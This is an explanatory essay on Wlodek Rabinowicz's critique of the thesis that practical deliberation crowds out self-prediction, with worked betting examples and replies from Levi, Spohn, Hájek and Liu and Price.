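# Wlodek Rabinowicz on whether practical deliberation crowds out self-prediction

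## What does it mean to say that deliberation crowds out prediction?

In decision theory, the study of how beliefs and preferences should guide choice, deliberation means working out what to do, and prediction means forming a view about what will happen. Some philosophers hold that a person cannot deliberate about an action and predict it at the same time. On their view, a person who is still deciding whether to do something has no view, in her role as decider, about how likely she is to do it. Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, summarized this claim as "deliberation crowds out prediction."

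Wlodek Rabinowicz is a Polish-Swedish philosopher and professor emeritus at Lund University who works on decision theory and ethics. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, published in *Erkenntnis* in 2002, he examined arguments by Levi and the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn for the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction, and concluded that they fail.

Suppose that Anna is deciding whether to walk to work or take the bus. A neighbour who has seen her leave on many mornings may reasonably think it 70% likely that she will walk. Anna knows her habits at least as well as the neighbour does. Can she also think it 70% likely while she is making up her mind? Liu and Price (2019) put the question in much the same form in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. Those who answer no think that such a probability has no place in the deliberation of someone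 who can walk or not as she pleases, however much data she has about her habits.

### Credences and bets

The 70% is a *credence*, a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An *option probability* is a deliberating agent's credence that she will choose a particular one of her present options.

An agent's credences affect her choice through the *expected utility* of each act. To calculate it, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much she values it) by her credence that the act would lead to that outcome, then adds up the products. If Anna assigns a utility of 10 to getting to work on time and 0 to being late, and is 80% confident that the bus would get her there on time, then taking the bus has an expected utility of 8. The calculation doesn't use her credence that she will take the bus.

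Decision theorists commonly measure credences by bets. A bet on a proposition A has a price C, which the buyer pays, and a stake S, which the buyer receives if A is true. The bet is *fair* for an agent if she is equally willing to buy it and to sell it at that price. Her *betting rate* for A is C/S for a fair bet. In Rabinowicz's example, the stake is 200 and the fair price is 90, so her betting rate is 90/200 = 0.45, which can be taken as her credence in A. A buyer gains 110 if A is true and loses 90 if it is false, so her expected gain is 0.45 × 110 − 0.55 × 90 = 0. The seller's expected gain is also 0, so the agent is indifferent between buying and selling.

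The method assumes that the highest price at which the agent would buy a bet equals the lowest at which she would sell it. It also assumes that the ratio of price to stake stays the same as the stake changes, so that at a rate of 0.45 a bet with a stake of 20 is fair at a price of 9. These idealisations are reasonable for small sums. Betting rates also provide an argument that credences should obey the laws of probability. In *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rabinowicz describes an agent whose rate is 1/2 for each of two incompatible propositions but only 3/4 for the claim that one of them is true. At a stake of 100, she will buy the two separate bets for 50 each and sell the combined bet for 75, so she loses 25 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a *Dutch book*.

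### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Rabinowicz distinguishes two readings of the slogan. According to the *weak thesis*, a deliberating agent does not assign probability 0 or 1 to any of her present options. According to the *strong thesis*, she assigns them no unconditional probability at all. The weak thesis allows Anna to think it 70% likely that she will walk, while the strong thesis rules this out. Many philosophers have held some version of the weak thesis, often stated in terms of certainty or knowledge. Fewer have defended the strong thesis, and the foremost of these are Spohn and Levi.

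The word "unconditional" matters. Anna may hold that if it rains she is 90% likely to take the bus, since that is a credence in one thing on the supposition of another. Yet the ban covers more than her options. Suppose she thinks that she is 50% likely to be late if she walks and 10% likely if she takes the bus. If she also had an unconditional credence of 0.38 that she will be late, she could calculate how likely she is to walk:

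P(walk) = [P(late) − P(late | bus)] / [P(late | walk) − P(late | bus)] = (0.38 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.7

Here P(late | bus) is her credence that she will be late, given that she takes the bus. A defender of the strong thesis must therefore say that she has no unconditional credence about being late, or about any other event whose probability depends on what she now chooses.

Immanuel Kant held an early form of the idea. He thought that one can regard an action from two standpoints, as a natural event with causes and as a free act. He wrote that even if we could predict a man's conduct as surely as an eclipse, we could still maintain that the man is free. Kant applied both standpoints to everyone's actions, whereas the later version that Rabinowicz describes contrasts a deliberator facing her own present options with an observer. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who gave the first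 systematic account of credence in terms of bets, was already close to the strong thesis in 1929. As Liu and Price point out, he thought that a person could believe to some degree that q would follow if she did p, without having any definite degree of belief that she would do p.

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, turned this idea into a rule for theorists: no adequate decision model may contain subjective probabilities for acts, except trivial ones such as the probability of an act given that same act. Levi, whom Spohn helped persuade of the strong thesis, was worried about norms. In *Rationality, prediction, and autonomous choice* (1989, reprinted in his book *The Covenant of Reason*, 1997), he argued that a person cannot use principles of rationality both as norms for self-criticism and as laws for predicting her own conduct, because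 if she could already predict that she would comply, there would be nothing for the norm to correct.

Most defenders limit the strong thesis to choices that the agent faces now. Spohn considered the remark that he was very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He took it as a prediction about circumstances, such as a warm spell or an offer of 1,000 marks to wear them, and added that the remark would be out of place once he had to decide whether to wear shorts. Levi is more liberal and lets an agent predict her later choices just as she predicts other people's. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, also argued that Spohn's rule is best read as applying to actions the agent can perform now. The philosopher Frederic Schick is an exception, as he extends the weak thesis to options that the agent expects to face in the future.

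In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, a reply for Rabinowicz's sixtieth birthday, Levi (2007) accepted the wording of the strong thesis in substance but called Rabinowicz's weak thesis false, mainly because probability 0 is not the same as impossibility. In an endless series of tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads settles at one half with probability 1. A series in which it never settles there has probability 0, but nobody can rule it out. Levi therefore restated the weak thesis: a deliberating agent should judge every one of her options to be a *serious possibility*, meaning that nothing she fully believes excludes it. An agent who meets Rabinowicz's condition also meets Levi's, but not vice versa. The difference seldom matters with only a few options, and Rabinowicz assumed for simplicity that an agent who gives an option probability 0 is certain she will not take it. Levi's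 "should" is more important, because he allows that people can have credences about their options while they deliberate but holds that such credences are useless to them.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, criticizes even Levi's version. She agrees that predicting and deciding are distinct, because the reasons that bear on whether to lose a match are quite different from the evidence about whether one will lose it. But she denies that being certain of what one will do prevents one from deciding to do it. In her example, a trusted friend assures a person that she will decide to adopt a child. The person believes the friend but has not yet decided, because she does not yet see the reasons as her friend expects she will. For Hieronymi, a decision makes sense so long as the outcome depends on it, and an outcome can depend on a decision that one fully expects to make. This is a good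 example against the view that certainty stops deliberation. Levi would still say that a person who fully believes she will adopt no longer has refusal as an option, so the remaining disagreement is about whether an option has to be something that, for all the agent believes, may happen.

### Where yesterday's prediction goes

The strong thesis raises a puzzle about time. On Monday evening Anna looks back over her mornings this year and concludes that she is 70% likely to walk on Tuesday. At eight on Tuesday she has the same evidence and remembers how she reached that estimate. Yet if the strong thesis is true, she can have no such estimate while she deliberates. Levi answers that she must *contract* her beliefs, giving up the estimate in order to choose. But people normally give up a well-founded estimate because they have learned something that undermines it, and Anna learns nothing about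 her habits by starting to deliberate.

Rabinowicz offers the defenders a weaker reading, close to a suggestion Spohn made in 1978. Suppose the mind has partly independent modules, one of which forms credences while another makes choices. The choosing module needs some credences, such as whether the bus will be on time, but it may have to work without access to Anna's credence about her own choice. Anna then still has the prediction on Tuesday morning, and can access it by switching from deciding to observing. Howard Sobel, another decision theorist, told Rabinowicz that this was common sense in fashionable terminology. If someone interrupts a deliberator to ask what she will do, she finds that she has an opinion, and it would be strange to suppose that she formed it only when asked.

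This solves the puzzle, but it concedes that Anna as a whole person does have an option probability. The strong thesis then reduces to a claim about which of her beliefs may enter into her choice, and its defender still has to explain why this one may not.

### Players who predict themselves

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and some of their standard assumptions seem to require the self-predictions that the two theses rule out. One is *common knowledge of rationality*, which means that every player knows that all the players, including herself, are rational, knows that they all know this, and so on without end. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that the game theorist Robert Aumann uses in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector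 gets 6 while the other player gets 0. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. A player who can work this out and knows that she is rational therefore knows that she will not cooperate, which contradicts the weak thesis.

Rabinowicz, drawing on Schick, thinks that game theory can mostly do without the assumption. Players act on what they believe, true or false, so belief can take the place of knowledge. And each player needs beliefs only about the rationality of the others. Under *mutual belief in rationality*, everyone believes that everyone else is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Anna may then believe that her opponent Ben thinks her rational, without believing that Ben is right. (Knowledge would not leave this open, because if Anna knows that Ben knows her to be rational, she knows that she is.) In the prisoner's dilemma nothing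 is lost by replacing knowledge with belief, since a player can find the better act by comparing payoffs and need not ask whether she will perform it. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey go further and hold that no principle of rationality obliges a player to believe even that her opponents are rational. Levi discusses their view in *Prediction, deliberation, and correlated equilibrium*, another chapter of his 1997 book.

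Rabinowicz is less confident about *common priors*. Aumann describes a set of possible states of the world, each specifying what every player does, and assumes that all players start with the same probabilities for these states. He proved that if every player is rational in every state, their actions form a *correlated equilibrium*. It is as if a referee drew a combination of actions at random and told each player only her own part. The arrangement is an equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying while the others obey.

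Aumann's example is the game of chicken. If both drivers give way, each gets 6. If one gives way and the other drives on, they get 2 and 7 respectively, and if both drive on, each gets 0. The referee gives probability 1/3 to each of the three combinations in which at least one driver gives way. A driver who is told to give way then thinks the other is equally likely to give way or drive on, so obeying is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 to her and disobeying (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. But she gives way in two of the three combinations, so the same prior gives her own action of giving way a probability of 2/3, and the strong thesis rules out such probabilities.

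Aumann foresaw the worry that he had turned choices into facts of nature. He answered that he models the situation from the viewpoint of an outside observer, and that a player's action belongs to the state of the world only because the other players do not know it. This is a fair reply about freedom of choice, but it does less to reconcile his model with the strong thesis, since he also has each player begin by looking at the whole picture as if she were the observer. Before her information arrives, the driver assigns a probability of 2/3 to giving way. Afterwards she knows her action, and the model has no stage in between at which she makes up her mind.

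Letting each player have a different prior does not help, because each prior still covers the player's own actions. It also makes the results much weaker, as Aumann shows with a game in which both players can expect to win 3 even though whatever one wins the other loses. Rabinowicz wrote that he did not know whether or how theorists could relax the assumption and keep their results. He conceded that the strong thesis might have serious repercussions here, and Levi took the concession as a reason to find out soon.

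### Predicting one's own later choices

When players move in turn, a player may need to predict what she herself will do at a later move. Rabinowicz gives a game with three moves. Anna moves first. If she goes down, the game ends and each player gets 9. If she goes up, Ben moves. If he goes down, the game ends and each player gets 0. If he goes up, Anna moves again, and each player gets 0 if she goes down or 10 if she goes up. *Backward induction* solves such a game by starting from the last move. There, Anna would go up, because 10 is more than 0. Ben, expecting this, would go up too. So Anna should go up at the start, since she will then get 10 instead of 9.

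Anna's opening move depends on what she predicts she will do later. If she is sure of Ben, going up is worth 10q, where q is her credence that she would go up at the end, and 10q is more than 9 only if q is above 0.9. Ben is less of a worry, since he loses nothing by going up. If the strong thesis covered future choices too, Anna could not assign q and would have no reason to give up the safe 9. Schick's extension of the weak thesis is milder, since it would still let her set q at 0.95. If the thesis is limited to present choices, backward induction still works, but Anna has to use the right probability. She cannot have an unconditional probability for her last move, because whether she reaches it depends on what she does now. She can have a probability of going up at the end if she goes up now, and she needs only that one.

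Levi replied that the consequences of the thesis are "legion", including, in his view, trouble for both evidential and causal decision theory, the two leading rival accounts of how to evaluate acts. He also used the thesis to challenge theorists' frequent practice of treating a problem with several stages, the *extensive form*, as equivalent to a single choice among complete plans, the *normal form*. In his simplest case, from *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, option A leads to a choice between 1 and 2, and option B leads to a choice between 3 and 4. In normal form the agent picks one of four plans, such as "A, then 2". In extensive form she chooses only between A and B, and can only predict whether she would later pick 1 or 2. If she cannot choose an act and predict it at the same time, the two forms describe different problems. Levi wanted this result because the economist Peter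 Hammond had used the equivalence to argue that a rational agent must be able to rank all her options in a complete order, and Levi thinks that people with conflicting values may reasonably be unable to.

Levi applies the same reasoning to money pumps. Rabinowicz describes an agent who prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z, and who will pay a small fee for each exchange she prefers. If she starts with x, then after three exchanges she has x again and has paid three fees. If the trader repeats every offer she refuses, she will make all three exchanges even though she foresees the result. Levi answers that refusing all three offers was not one of her options at the start, because she could not then control her later answers. In his view, her preferences have cost her money, like a tax, but she has not chosen irrationally.

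These conclusions probably do not need the strong thesis, though. They follow from the premise that an agent does not now control her later choices. Rabinowicz uses that premise in his own money pump, even though he doubts that deliberation crowds out prediction. An agent who assigns a probability of 0.7 to her choosing A may be just as unable to settle today what she will do after A as an agent who assigns no probability to it.

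## Do bets show that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for its options?

Spohn and Levi assume that credences guide action, partly by determining which bets a person will accept. If a credence is a betting rate, an agent has no credence in anything for which she cannot have a betting rate. Spohn and Levi argue that she cannot have a usable betting rate for an action she is deciding whether to take. Rabinowicz doubts that credences and bets are so closely connected, but he grants the connection at first to see whether the arguments succeed if it holds.

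The same example illustrates all of them. On a wet morning, taking the bus is worth 10 to Anna and walking is worth 6. Prices and stakes are in the same units of utility.

### Spohn's argument from the size of the gain

Anna's willingness to bet on whether the bus will be late depends on the price of the bet relative to the stake. Spohn argued that her willingness to bet on her own act depends only on how much she would gain.

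Rabinowicz illustrates this with two bets. Suppose someone offers Anna a bet on her walking, with a price of 10 and a stake of 15. If she buys it and walks, she gains 5 from the bet, so walking is now worth 11 and beats the bus. If the price is 4 and the stake 6, she would gain only 2, and walking would be worth 8, which is less than the bus. In general, the bet attracts her if

eu(walk) + (S − C) > eu(bus),

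where eu is expected utility, S the stake and C the price. Here that means a net gain of more than 4. But the ratio of price to stake is 2/3 in both bets. If her credence that she will walk worked like her credence that the bus will be late, she would want both bets if it was above 2/3 and neither if it was below.

She would also buy a bet with a price of 95 and a stake of 100, since it too brings a gain of 5, although the ratio is now 0.95. So for any betting rate below 1 that one might ascribe to her, there is a worse bet that she would still buy. (The argument has no force against a rate of exactly 1, because a worse bet than that could only lose her money.)

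Liu and Price explain the result through Ramsey's theory, in which a person's choices among gambles reveal her credences. They compare the gambles to a row of switches that she can set on or off, and the pattern she chooses shows what she believes about the world. A further gamble on how she will set one of the switches only adds a reward for setting it that way, so her response shows what she wants, not how likely she thought she was to set it that way.

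Rabinowicz replies that Anna should buy the first bet only if she is sure that she will walk once she has bought it. If she might take the bus, she might lose the 10 she paid. Having control over whether she walks doesn't make her sure. She may be certain that she would walk if she decided to, and still be unsure whether she will decide to, because betting on an act is not the same as deciding to do it. She could be sure if she were certain of her own rationality, since walking would be the better act once she had bought the bet. But she would then be certain which act she will do, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and the weak thesis rules this out. Spohn's argument for the strong thesis would therefore depend on denying the weak one, which he surely did not intend.

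### When the offer changes the probability

Rabinowicz thinks that Spohn's idea can do without this certainty, and he repairs the argument himself. Suppose that, with no bet on offer, Anna thinks it 20% likely that she will walk. Then someone offers her the bet with a price of 10 and a stake of 15. Once she has bought it, walking is worth 11 to her and taking the bus is worth 10 − 10 = 0, so she thinks it 95% likely that she would walk. Because the bet makes walking her best option, she also thinks it 90% likely that she will buy it. If her chance of walking without the bet stays at 20%, her credence that she will walk is now

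0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875.

The offer has raised it from 0.2 to 0.875. A betting rate is a disposition to accept certain bets if offered, and such a disposition should not depend on whether anyone offers them. So no betting rate can measure the credence Anna had before the offer, and if credences are betting rates, she had none.

This argument needs only probabilities, so it avoids the fault in Spohn's version. The trouble is that it proves too much. Suppose the bet is about whether Anna will walk next Tuesday. The offer changes her credence in just the same way, since holding the bet would give her a reason to walk when Tuesday comes. She would then have no credences about her future acts either. Rabinowicz also derives this result from the probability calculus. If Anna had a credence of 0.875 that she will walk on Tuesday, and the same conditional credences as before, the formula that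 turned her credence about being late into a probability of walking would also give the probability that she buys the bet today:

P(buy) = (0.875 − 0.2) / (0.95 − 0.2) = 0.9

Buying the bet is one of her present options, so under the strong thesis she cannot have this probability. Alan Hájek similarly criticizes Spohn's original argument in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He objects that deliberation plays no part in the argument, so it should apply equally to future acts that the agent is not yet deliberating about.

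Some philosophers might accept this. Spohn seems to have considered it in 1978, but by 1999 he allowed an agent to have probabilities for her future acts. Levi had always allowed them. Both therefore need a reason why the argument applies to present acts but not to future ones.

A possible reason involves a bet that the agent forgets. Suppose that if Anna buys the bet on next Tuesday's walk, she will forget it at once. It will remain in force, but she will learn of it only after she has walked or taken the bus. She knows that such a bet gives her no extra reason to walk, so the offer doesn't change her credence. The price she is willing to pay can therefore measure that credence, and the argument fails for future acts. But if she could also forget a bet on what she is about to do now, the argument would fail for present acts too, and so would Spohn's, since she could not count on the bet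 to influence her choice.

A defender of the strong thesis can answer the objection that bets like this are pure fiction by pointing out that betting rates always involve some fiction. Even a bet on the weather may change a person's credence, because she may suspect that whoever offers it knows something she does not. Theorists set this aside by imagining a bookmaker with no hidden motives, or offers generated by a random device. It is at least logically possible to forget a bet before a later act, but Anna has no time to forget when she chooses the bet and the act at the same moment. The defender can therefore use forgotten bets to protect predictions of future acts and still apply the repaired argument to present ones.

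This answer raises a difficulty, though. If Anna settles the bet and the act at the same moment, she may be making one choice among combinations of a bet and an act rather than two separate choices, and Levi built his argument on that idea.

### Levi's four options

Levi considers a bet on the option the agent likes best, which for Anna is taking the bus. Suppose the bet has a stake of 10 and a price C. She now has four options:

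| Anna's choice | Value | If the price is 8 | If the price is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the bet and take the bus | 10 + (10 − C) | 12 | 10 |
| Refuse the bet and take the bus | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Buy the bet and walk | 6 − C | −2 | −4 |
| Refuse the bet and walk | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At a price of 8, she does best to buy the bet and take the bus. At a price of 10, she can break even by buying the bet and taking the bus, since that guarantees she wins. She does better without the bet only if it costs more than 10. The most she would pay is therefore the whole stake, which makes her betting rate 10/10 = 1. If her credence equals her betting rate, she is certain that she will take the bus and gives walking a probability of 0.

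So if Anna assigns probabilities to her options, walking is not a feasible option for her on Levi's version of the weak thesis. By the same reasoning, no inferior option is feasible in any choice. The principles of rational choice then have nothing to rule out, so they cannot be the norms for self-criticism that Levi takes them to be. He concludes that she should not assign these probabilities.

A fair price must also be one at which Anna would sell. With a stake of 10, she could sell the bet for 10, walk, keep the 10 and end up with 16, so the stake is large enough to make the worse act worth doing. A smaller stake avoids this problem. With a stake of 3, Anna would pay up to 3 for the bet and would not sell it for less than 3, so her betting rate is again 1. Small stakes stop a bet from changing which act is best, as one did in Spohn's example, but they give her no betting rate between 0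 and 1.

Rabinowicz objects to the step from the combination to the bet. Anna is willing to buy the bet and take the bus. It does not follow that she is willing to buy the bet. Suppose she thinks it only 80% likely that she will take the bus if she buys the bet at the full price of 10. The bet itself then has an expected value of

0.8 × (10 − 10) + 0.2 × (−10) = −2.

She should refuse the bet unless buying it would make her more likely to choose well. On these figures a fair price would be 8, which corresponds to a credence of 0.8, not 1.

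He compares Anna to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. The motorist is willing to swerve into another lane and accelerate, and would rather do both than only swerve. But if he doubts that he will swerve, he is not willing to accelerate, because accelerating without swerving is dangerous. Similarly, the value of the bet on the bus depends on whether Anna takes the bus, so one cannot infer what she would pay for the bet from what she would pay for the pair.

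### Levi's defence

Levi answered in 2007 that this doubt does not arise in the case he described. Anna's options include "buy the bet and take the bus" as a single item. To regard something as an option, she must be certain that she will carry it out if she chooses it. If she fears that she may buy the bet and then walk, the combination is not one of her options, and Rabinowicz has changed the example.

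Levi also denies that there is a betting rate for taking the bus regardless of context. If Anna can choose whether to take the bus, she chooses the bet together with the act. If she cannot, perhaps because someone else will decide how she gets to work, her only choice is whether to buy the bet. Unless she is prone to wishful thinking, her preference for the bus then doesn't affect the price she would pay, and that price shows how likely she thinks she is to take it. A bet considered on its own belongs to this second situation, but there she is not deliberating about the bus, so Levi sees no conflict with his thesis and even suggests that Rabinowicz's objection supports it.

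Levi seems to be right about an act and a bet that Anna chooses together. But the motorist may press the accelerator and then fail to swerve, and Anna may buy a bet at eight and walk at ten past. At eight, her journey is still a future act, and Levi doesn't object to predicting future acts. Rabinowicz's figure of 80% depends on a time gap between the bet and the decision to take the bus, which is absent from Levi's example.

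But the reply also makes it less clear what we can learn from a betting rate of 1. Anna would pay the full stake, even if she had been quite unsure a moment earlier what she would choose, because she can make sure she wins the bet. Her price reflects her control over the result rather than her prior confidence. Levi himself says that the price in this situation doesn't reveal a degree of belief that she will do the act. The two philosophers thus agree that we can't infer from Anna's bets how likely she thought she was to take the bus. They disagree about whether she could still have had a degree of belief about it.

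Levi also says Rabinowicz misdescribed his position, because he does not hold that an agent who has credences about her options is incoherent. Anna could, without contradiction, be certain that she will take the bus and regard herself as having no choice. This result is unacceptable only to someone who wants the principles of choice to rule something out at least some of the time. Levi adds that his argument depends on equating credence with betting rate. He admits that he did not say so in his two earlier presentations and cannot blame Rabinowicz for missing it. Without the equation, Anna may have credences about her options, but Levi calls them useless because she can't use them to calculate expected values.

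Hájek raises a different objection. Even if Anna is certain that she will choose rationally, she may not yet know which choice is rational. Until she has compared the bus with walking, she can think she may do either. Levi assumes in his calculation that she has already compared them. One could reply that an ideally rational agent sees the answer at once, but Hájek points out that such an agent has no need to deliberate. He also denies that Anna has to be certain of her own rationality, since her evidence about it is rarely conclusive. These are good objections to any argument that depends on what a person believes while deliberating. They are weaker against the claim that, once she can see which option is best, she would stake the full amount on it.

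Options of equal value raise a further problem. Suppose taking the bus and walking are both worth 10 to Anna, and someone offers her a bet on one or the other, but not both. Rabinowicz notes that by Levi's reasoning she should be willing to pay the full stake for either bet, since she could then do the matching act and lose nothing. Her betting rate would be 1 for each act, though she can do only one of them. Credences that add up to 2 are incoherent, so the strong thesis would follow without any premise about which options are feasible.

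Levi replies that the result would be absurd and that his argument does not lead to it. If a and b are equally good and c is worse, he says, the agent should pay the full stake for a bet that she will do either a or b, because she is then certain that she will do one of them and c is no longer feasible. Levi leaves open how much she should pay for a bet on a alone, and adds that no rational agent would pay the full stake for both a bet on a and a bet on b. That is correct, but Rabinowicz offers Anna only one of these bets. If she can choose the bet on a and the act a together, she can be as sure of winning as she was when a was the only best option. Levi does not explain why her price should be the full stake in one case and undetermined in the other.

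Hájek uses ties to argue that a deliberating agent can have probabilities for its options. A diner who likes red and white wine equally may toss a fair coin to decide, and should then think each equally likely. A defender of the strong thesis could answer that the diner chose only to toss the coin, and that the choice of wine is not up to him again until the coin lands.

### Credence without a betting rate

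Rabinowicz eventually concedes that if all credences were betting rates, a deliberating agent would have none about her present options. If Anna must choose the bet and the act together, she cannot consider a bet on the act by itself, so it makes no sense to ask for her betting rate. If she can somehow make the two choices separately but at the same moment, the repaired version of Spohn's argument applies, because the offer changes her credence and she has no time to forget the offer. Either way, her bets cannot measure the credence she had before the offer.

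Rabinowicz takes a credence to be a strength of belief. A person's bets are ordinarily good evidence of it, but not when the offer of a bet would itself change the credence. He concludes that in these cases the betting rate and the credence can differ, and that the agent may still have a credence.

Hájek gives an example that has nothing to do with choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop sharply. Nobody would conclude that he had no credence about falling asleep before the money was mentioned. Hájek adds that Levi does not always treat betting rates as a guide to credences. Some philosophers argue that a person who revises her credences in a non-standard way is open to a Dutch book. Levi replies that she would foresee the loss and refuse some of the bets,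 even though her credences make each of them fair.

The decision theorist James Joyce likewise holds, in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002), that Levi's arguments rest on a flawed model of how to measure belief. In a passage that Liu and Price quote, he says the failure of ordinary wagers shows only that a deliberating agent's credences about its options are hard to measure.

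Liu and Price think the answer depends on the meaning of "credence". In Ramsey's theory, to have a credence is to be disposed to choose some gambles over others, so a deliberating agent has no credences about her present options. But the theory is easy to extend. They imagine a man whose digital assistant estimates what he will do from his past purchases and restaurant bookings. If the assistant's estimates count as his credences wherever he has none of his own, he has credences about his present options too. Liu and Price agree with Rabinowicz if he means only that such extended theories are possible, but they suspect he also thinks they are more realistic.

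The case of falling asleep gives him some reason to think so. A defender of the betting definition could say that a bet Hájek forgets before going to bed can measure his credence, whereas no such bet can measure a credence about a present choice. But the forgotten bet would only reveal confidence he already has from years of falling asleep. Anna's estimate of how often she walks rests on the same kind of evidence, and the betting arguments give her no reason to think this evidence weakens when she starts to deliberate.

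## If option probabilities exist, what are they and what use are they?

Rabinowicz's reply to the betting arguments means that option probabilities can't be measured in the usual way. A bet on walking gives Anna a reason to walk, so it changes the credence it is meant to measure. Rabinowicz therefore describes what he calls a *betting commitment*, which should give her no such reason. Anna agrees on a stake and a price, and commits to either buying or selling the bet, whichever the other party demands. She will gain by walking if she has to buy and by taking the bus if she has to sell, but she has no idea which it will be.

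Suppose her credence that she will walk is 0.45 and the stake is 200. Buying the bet at price C then has an expected value of 0.45 × 200 − C = 90 − C, and selling it has an expected value of C − 90.

| Price | If she has to buy | If she has to sell | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | −10 | 10 | −10 |

Because Anna has no probability for what the other party will demand, Rabinowicz uses a decision rule that Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982. The agent finds each act's lowest expected utility under any of the probabilities she takes seriously, then chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. Refusing the commitment is always worth 0, while accepting it at a price of 100 could be worth −10, so Anna refuses. She accepts only at 90, and her credence is 90/200.

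Rabinowicz admits that this method would be hard to use. People nearly always have some inkling of what the other party wants, and if Anna suspects that she will have to buy, the commitment gives her a reason to walk after all. The result also depends on the decision rule. Levi's rule first selects the acts with the highest expected utility under at least one of the probabilities the agent takes seriously, and then picks the one whose worst outcome is least bad. At a price of 90, accepting and refusing both have an expected utility of 0. But if Anna accepts, she could lose 90 (if she buys and takes the bus) or 110 (if she sells and walks), so under Levi's rule she should refuse.

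Two further difficulties arise. If Anna also applies Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule to her journey, the commitment could cost her 110 if she walks and 90 if she takes the bus, so it counts slightly against walking. A stake of 2 would reduce this difference from 20 to 0.2, which matters only if the options are nearly tied. Levi's idea that she chooses the act and the bet together raises a more serious difficulty. If "accept and take the bus" is a single option, she knows that she would lose the whole price if she had to buy, so she will refuse at any price above 0. She reveals her credence of 0.45 only if she can assess the commitment separately from her journey, and Levi denies that she can do this while deliberating about the journey.

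### The argument from uselessness

Spohn has a simpler argument that doesn't involve bets. To choose, Anna needs to know what would follow from walking and from taking the bus, and how much she would like the results. She then takes the option she likes better, "be its probability as it may". Neither her choices nor her preferences would reveal a probability for the option, so Spohn sees no sense in ascribing one to her. He told Rabinowicz that this argument is what makes the strong thesis intuitively plausible.

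Hájek quotes the philosopher Edward Elliott, who objects that in standard decision theory an agent also has no use for her preferences about events she cannot influence. Anna's wish for a sunny day makes no difference by itself to her choice, since she cannot affect the weather. She still has the wish, so people can evidently have attitudes that play no part in a choice.

Rabinowicz replies to Spohn by asking what harm the probability would do. Anna's estimate of 70% helped her plan on Monday. To justify her giving it up on Tuesday, Spohn would have to show that it damages her deliberation, but he has argued only that it doesn't help.

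Rabinowicz adds that an option probability may help after all, by saving effort. If cycling looks unattractive at first glance and Anna thinks she is very unlikely to end up cycling, she can reasonably give it little thought. This works well if her low credence comes from having compared cycling with the alternatives many times. But if it comes from habit alone, she may never notice that cycling has become her best option, and neglecting it keeps her credence low.

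Finally, Rabinowicz says that an agent's inclinations change as she deliberates. As Anna leans towards walking, she may become more confident that she will walk, and that confidence may change how attractive walking looks to her. His example is Death in Damascus, a problem in which each option looks worse as the agent becomes more confident of choosing it. He thinks option probabilities help explain why such an agent keeps changing her mind.

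Spohn replied privately that the points about effort and changing inclinations concern the process of deliberating. He considers decision theory "entirely inadequate" as a theory of that process and thinks no adequate theory of it exists. Hájek would disagree, since he cites models by Brian Skyrms (1990) and Frank Arntzenius (2008) in which deliberation consists largely of revising one's option probabilities. Spohn's distinction between the process and the theory is reasonable, but it weakens his own argument. If decision theory only describes which option is best given an agent's beliefs and desires, we can infer little from its lack of option probabilities about what she believes while she is making up her mind, which is what the strong thesis is about.

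### Credences that come and go

Hájek thinks the strong thesis also conflicts with widely accepted principles about credences. One is *conditionalization*, which requires that when an agent learns E, her new credence in any proposition X equal her old credence in X given E. Under the strong thesis, Anna's 70% disappears without any new evidence, and a credence reappears once she has decided. Another is Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle*, which requires an agent's present credence to equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to have each one. On Monday, Anna knows that she will have no credence at eight on Tuesday, so she has no later credences for that time to average.

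He also describes cases in which an agent doesn't know that she is reading about herself. Suppose Anna studies a file on an unnamed commuter and concludes that this person is 70% likely to walk today. It would be odd if she had to give up this estimate on learning that the file is about her. If she never learns this, she violates the strong thesis without being able to tell.

In more ordinary examples, a diner who is still choosing can judge that he is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and less likely still to order a shot of petrol. Someone torn between two jobs may think she is more likely to take one of them when that employer adds $10,000 to the salary, even though she still hasn't decided. Huw Price had argued that, from her own perspective, an agent has no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek replies that she usually has more evidence than anyone else,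 because she knows about her past choices and can notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that gaps in a person's credences are common and harmless. (DARC is Hájek's acronym for the strong thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) In their example, Miss Marple is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something relevant, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. A constable who then reported that she is 75% confident would be misleading, but she doesn't have a new figure yet. Anyone who takes time to update will have such gaps. If Marple knew at breakfast that new evidence would arrive at lunch, she would violate the Reflection Principle just as Anna does. Liu and Price conclude that nobody should apply these principles so literally to real reasoners. They think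 a person who deliberates is also updating, in this case her view of what she will do.

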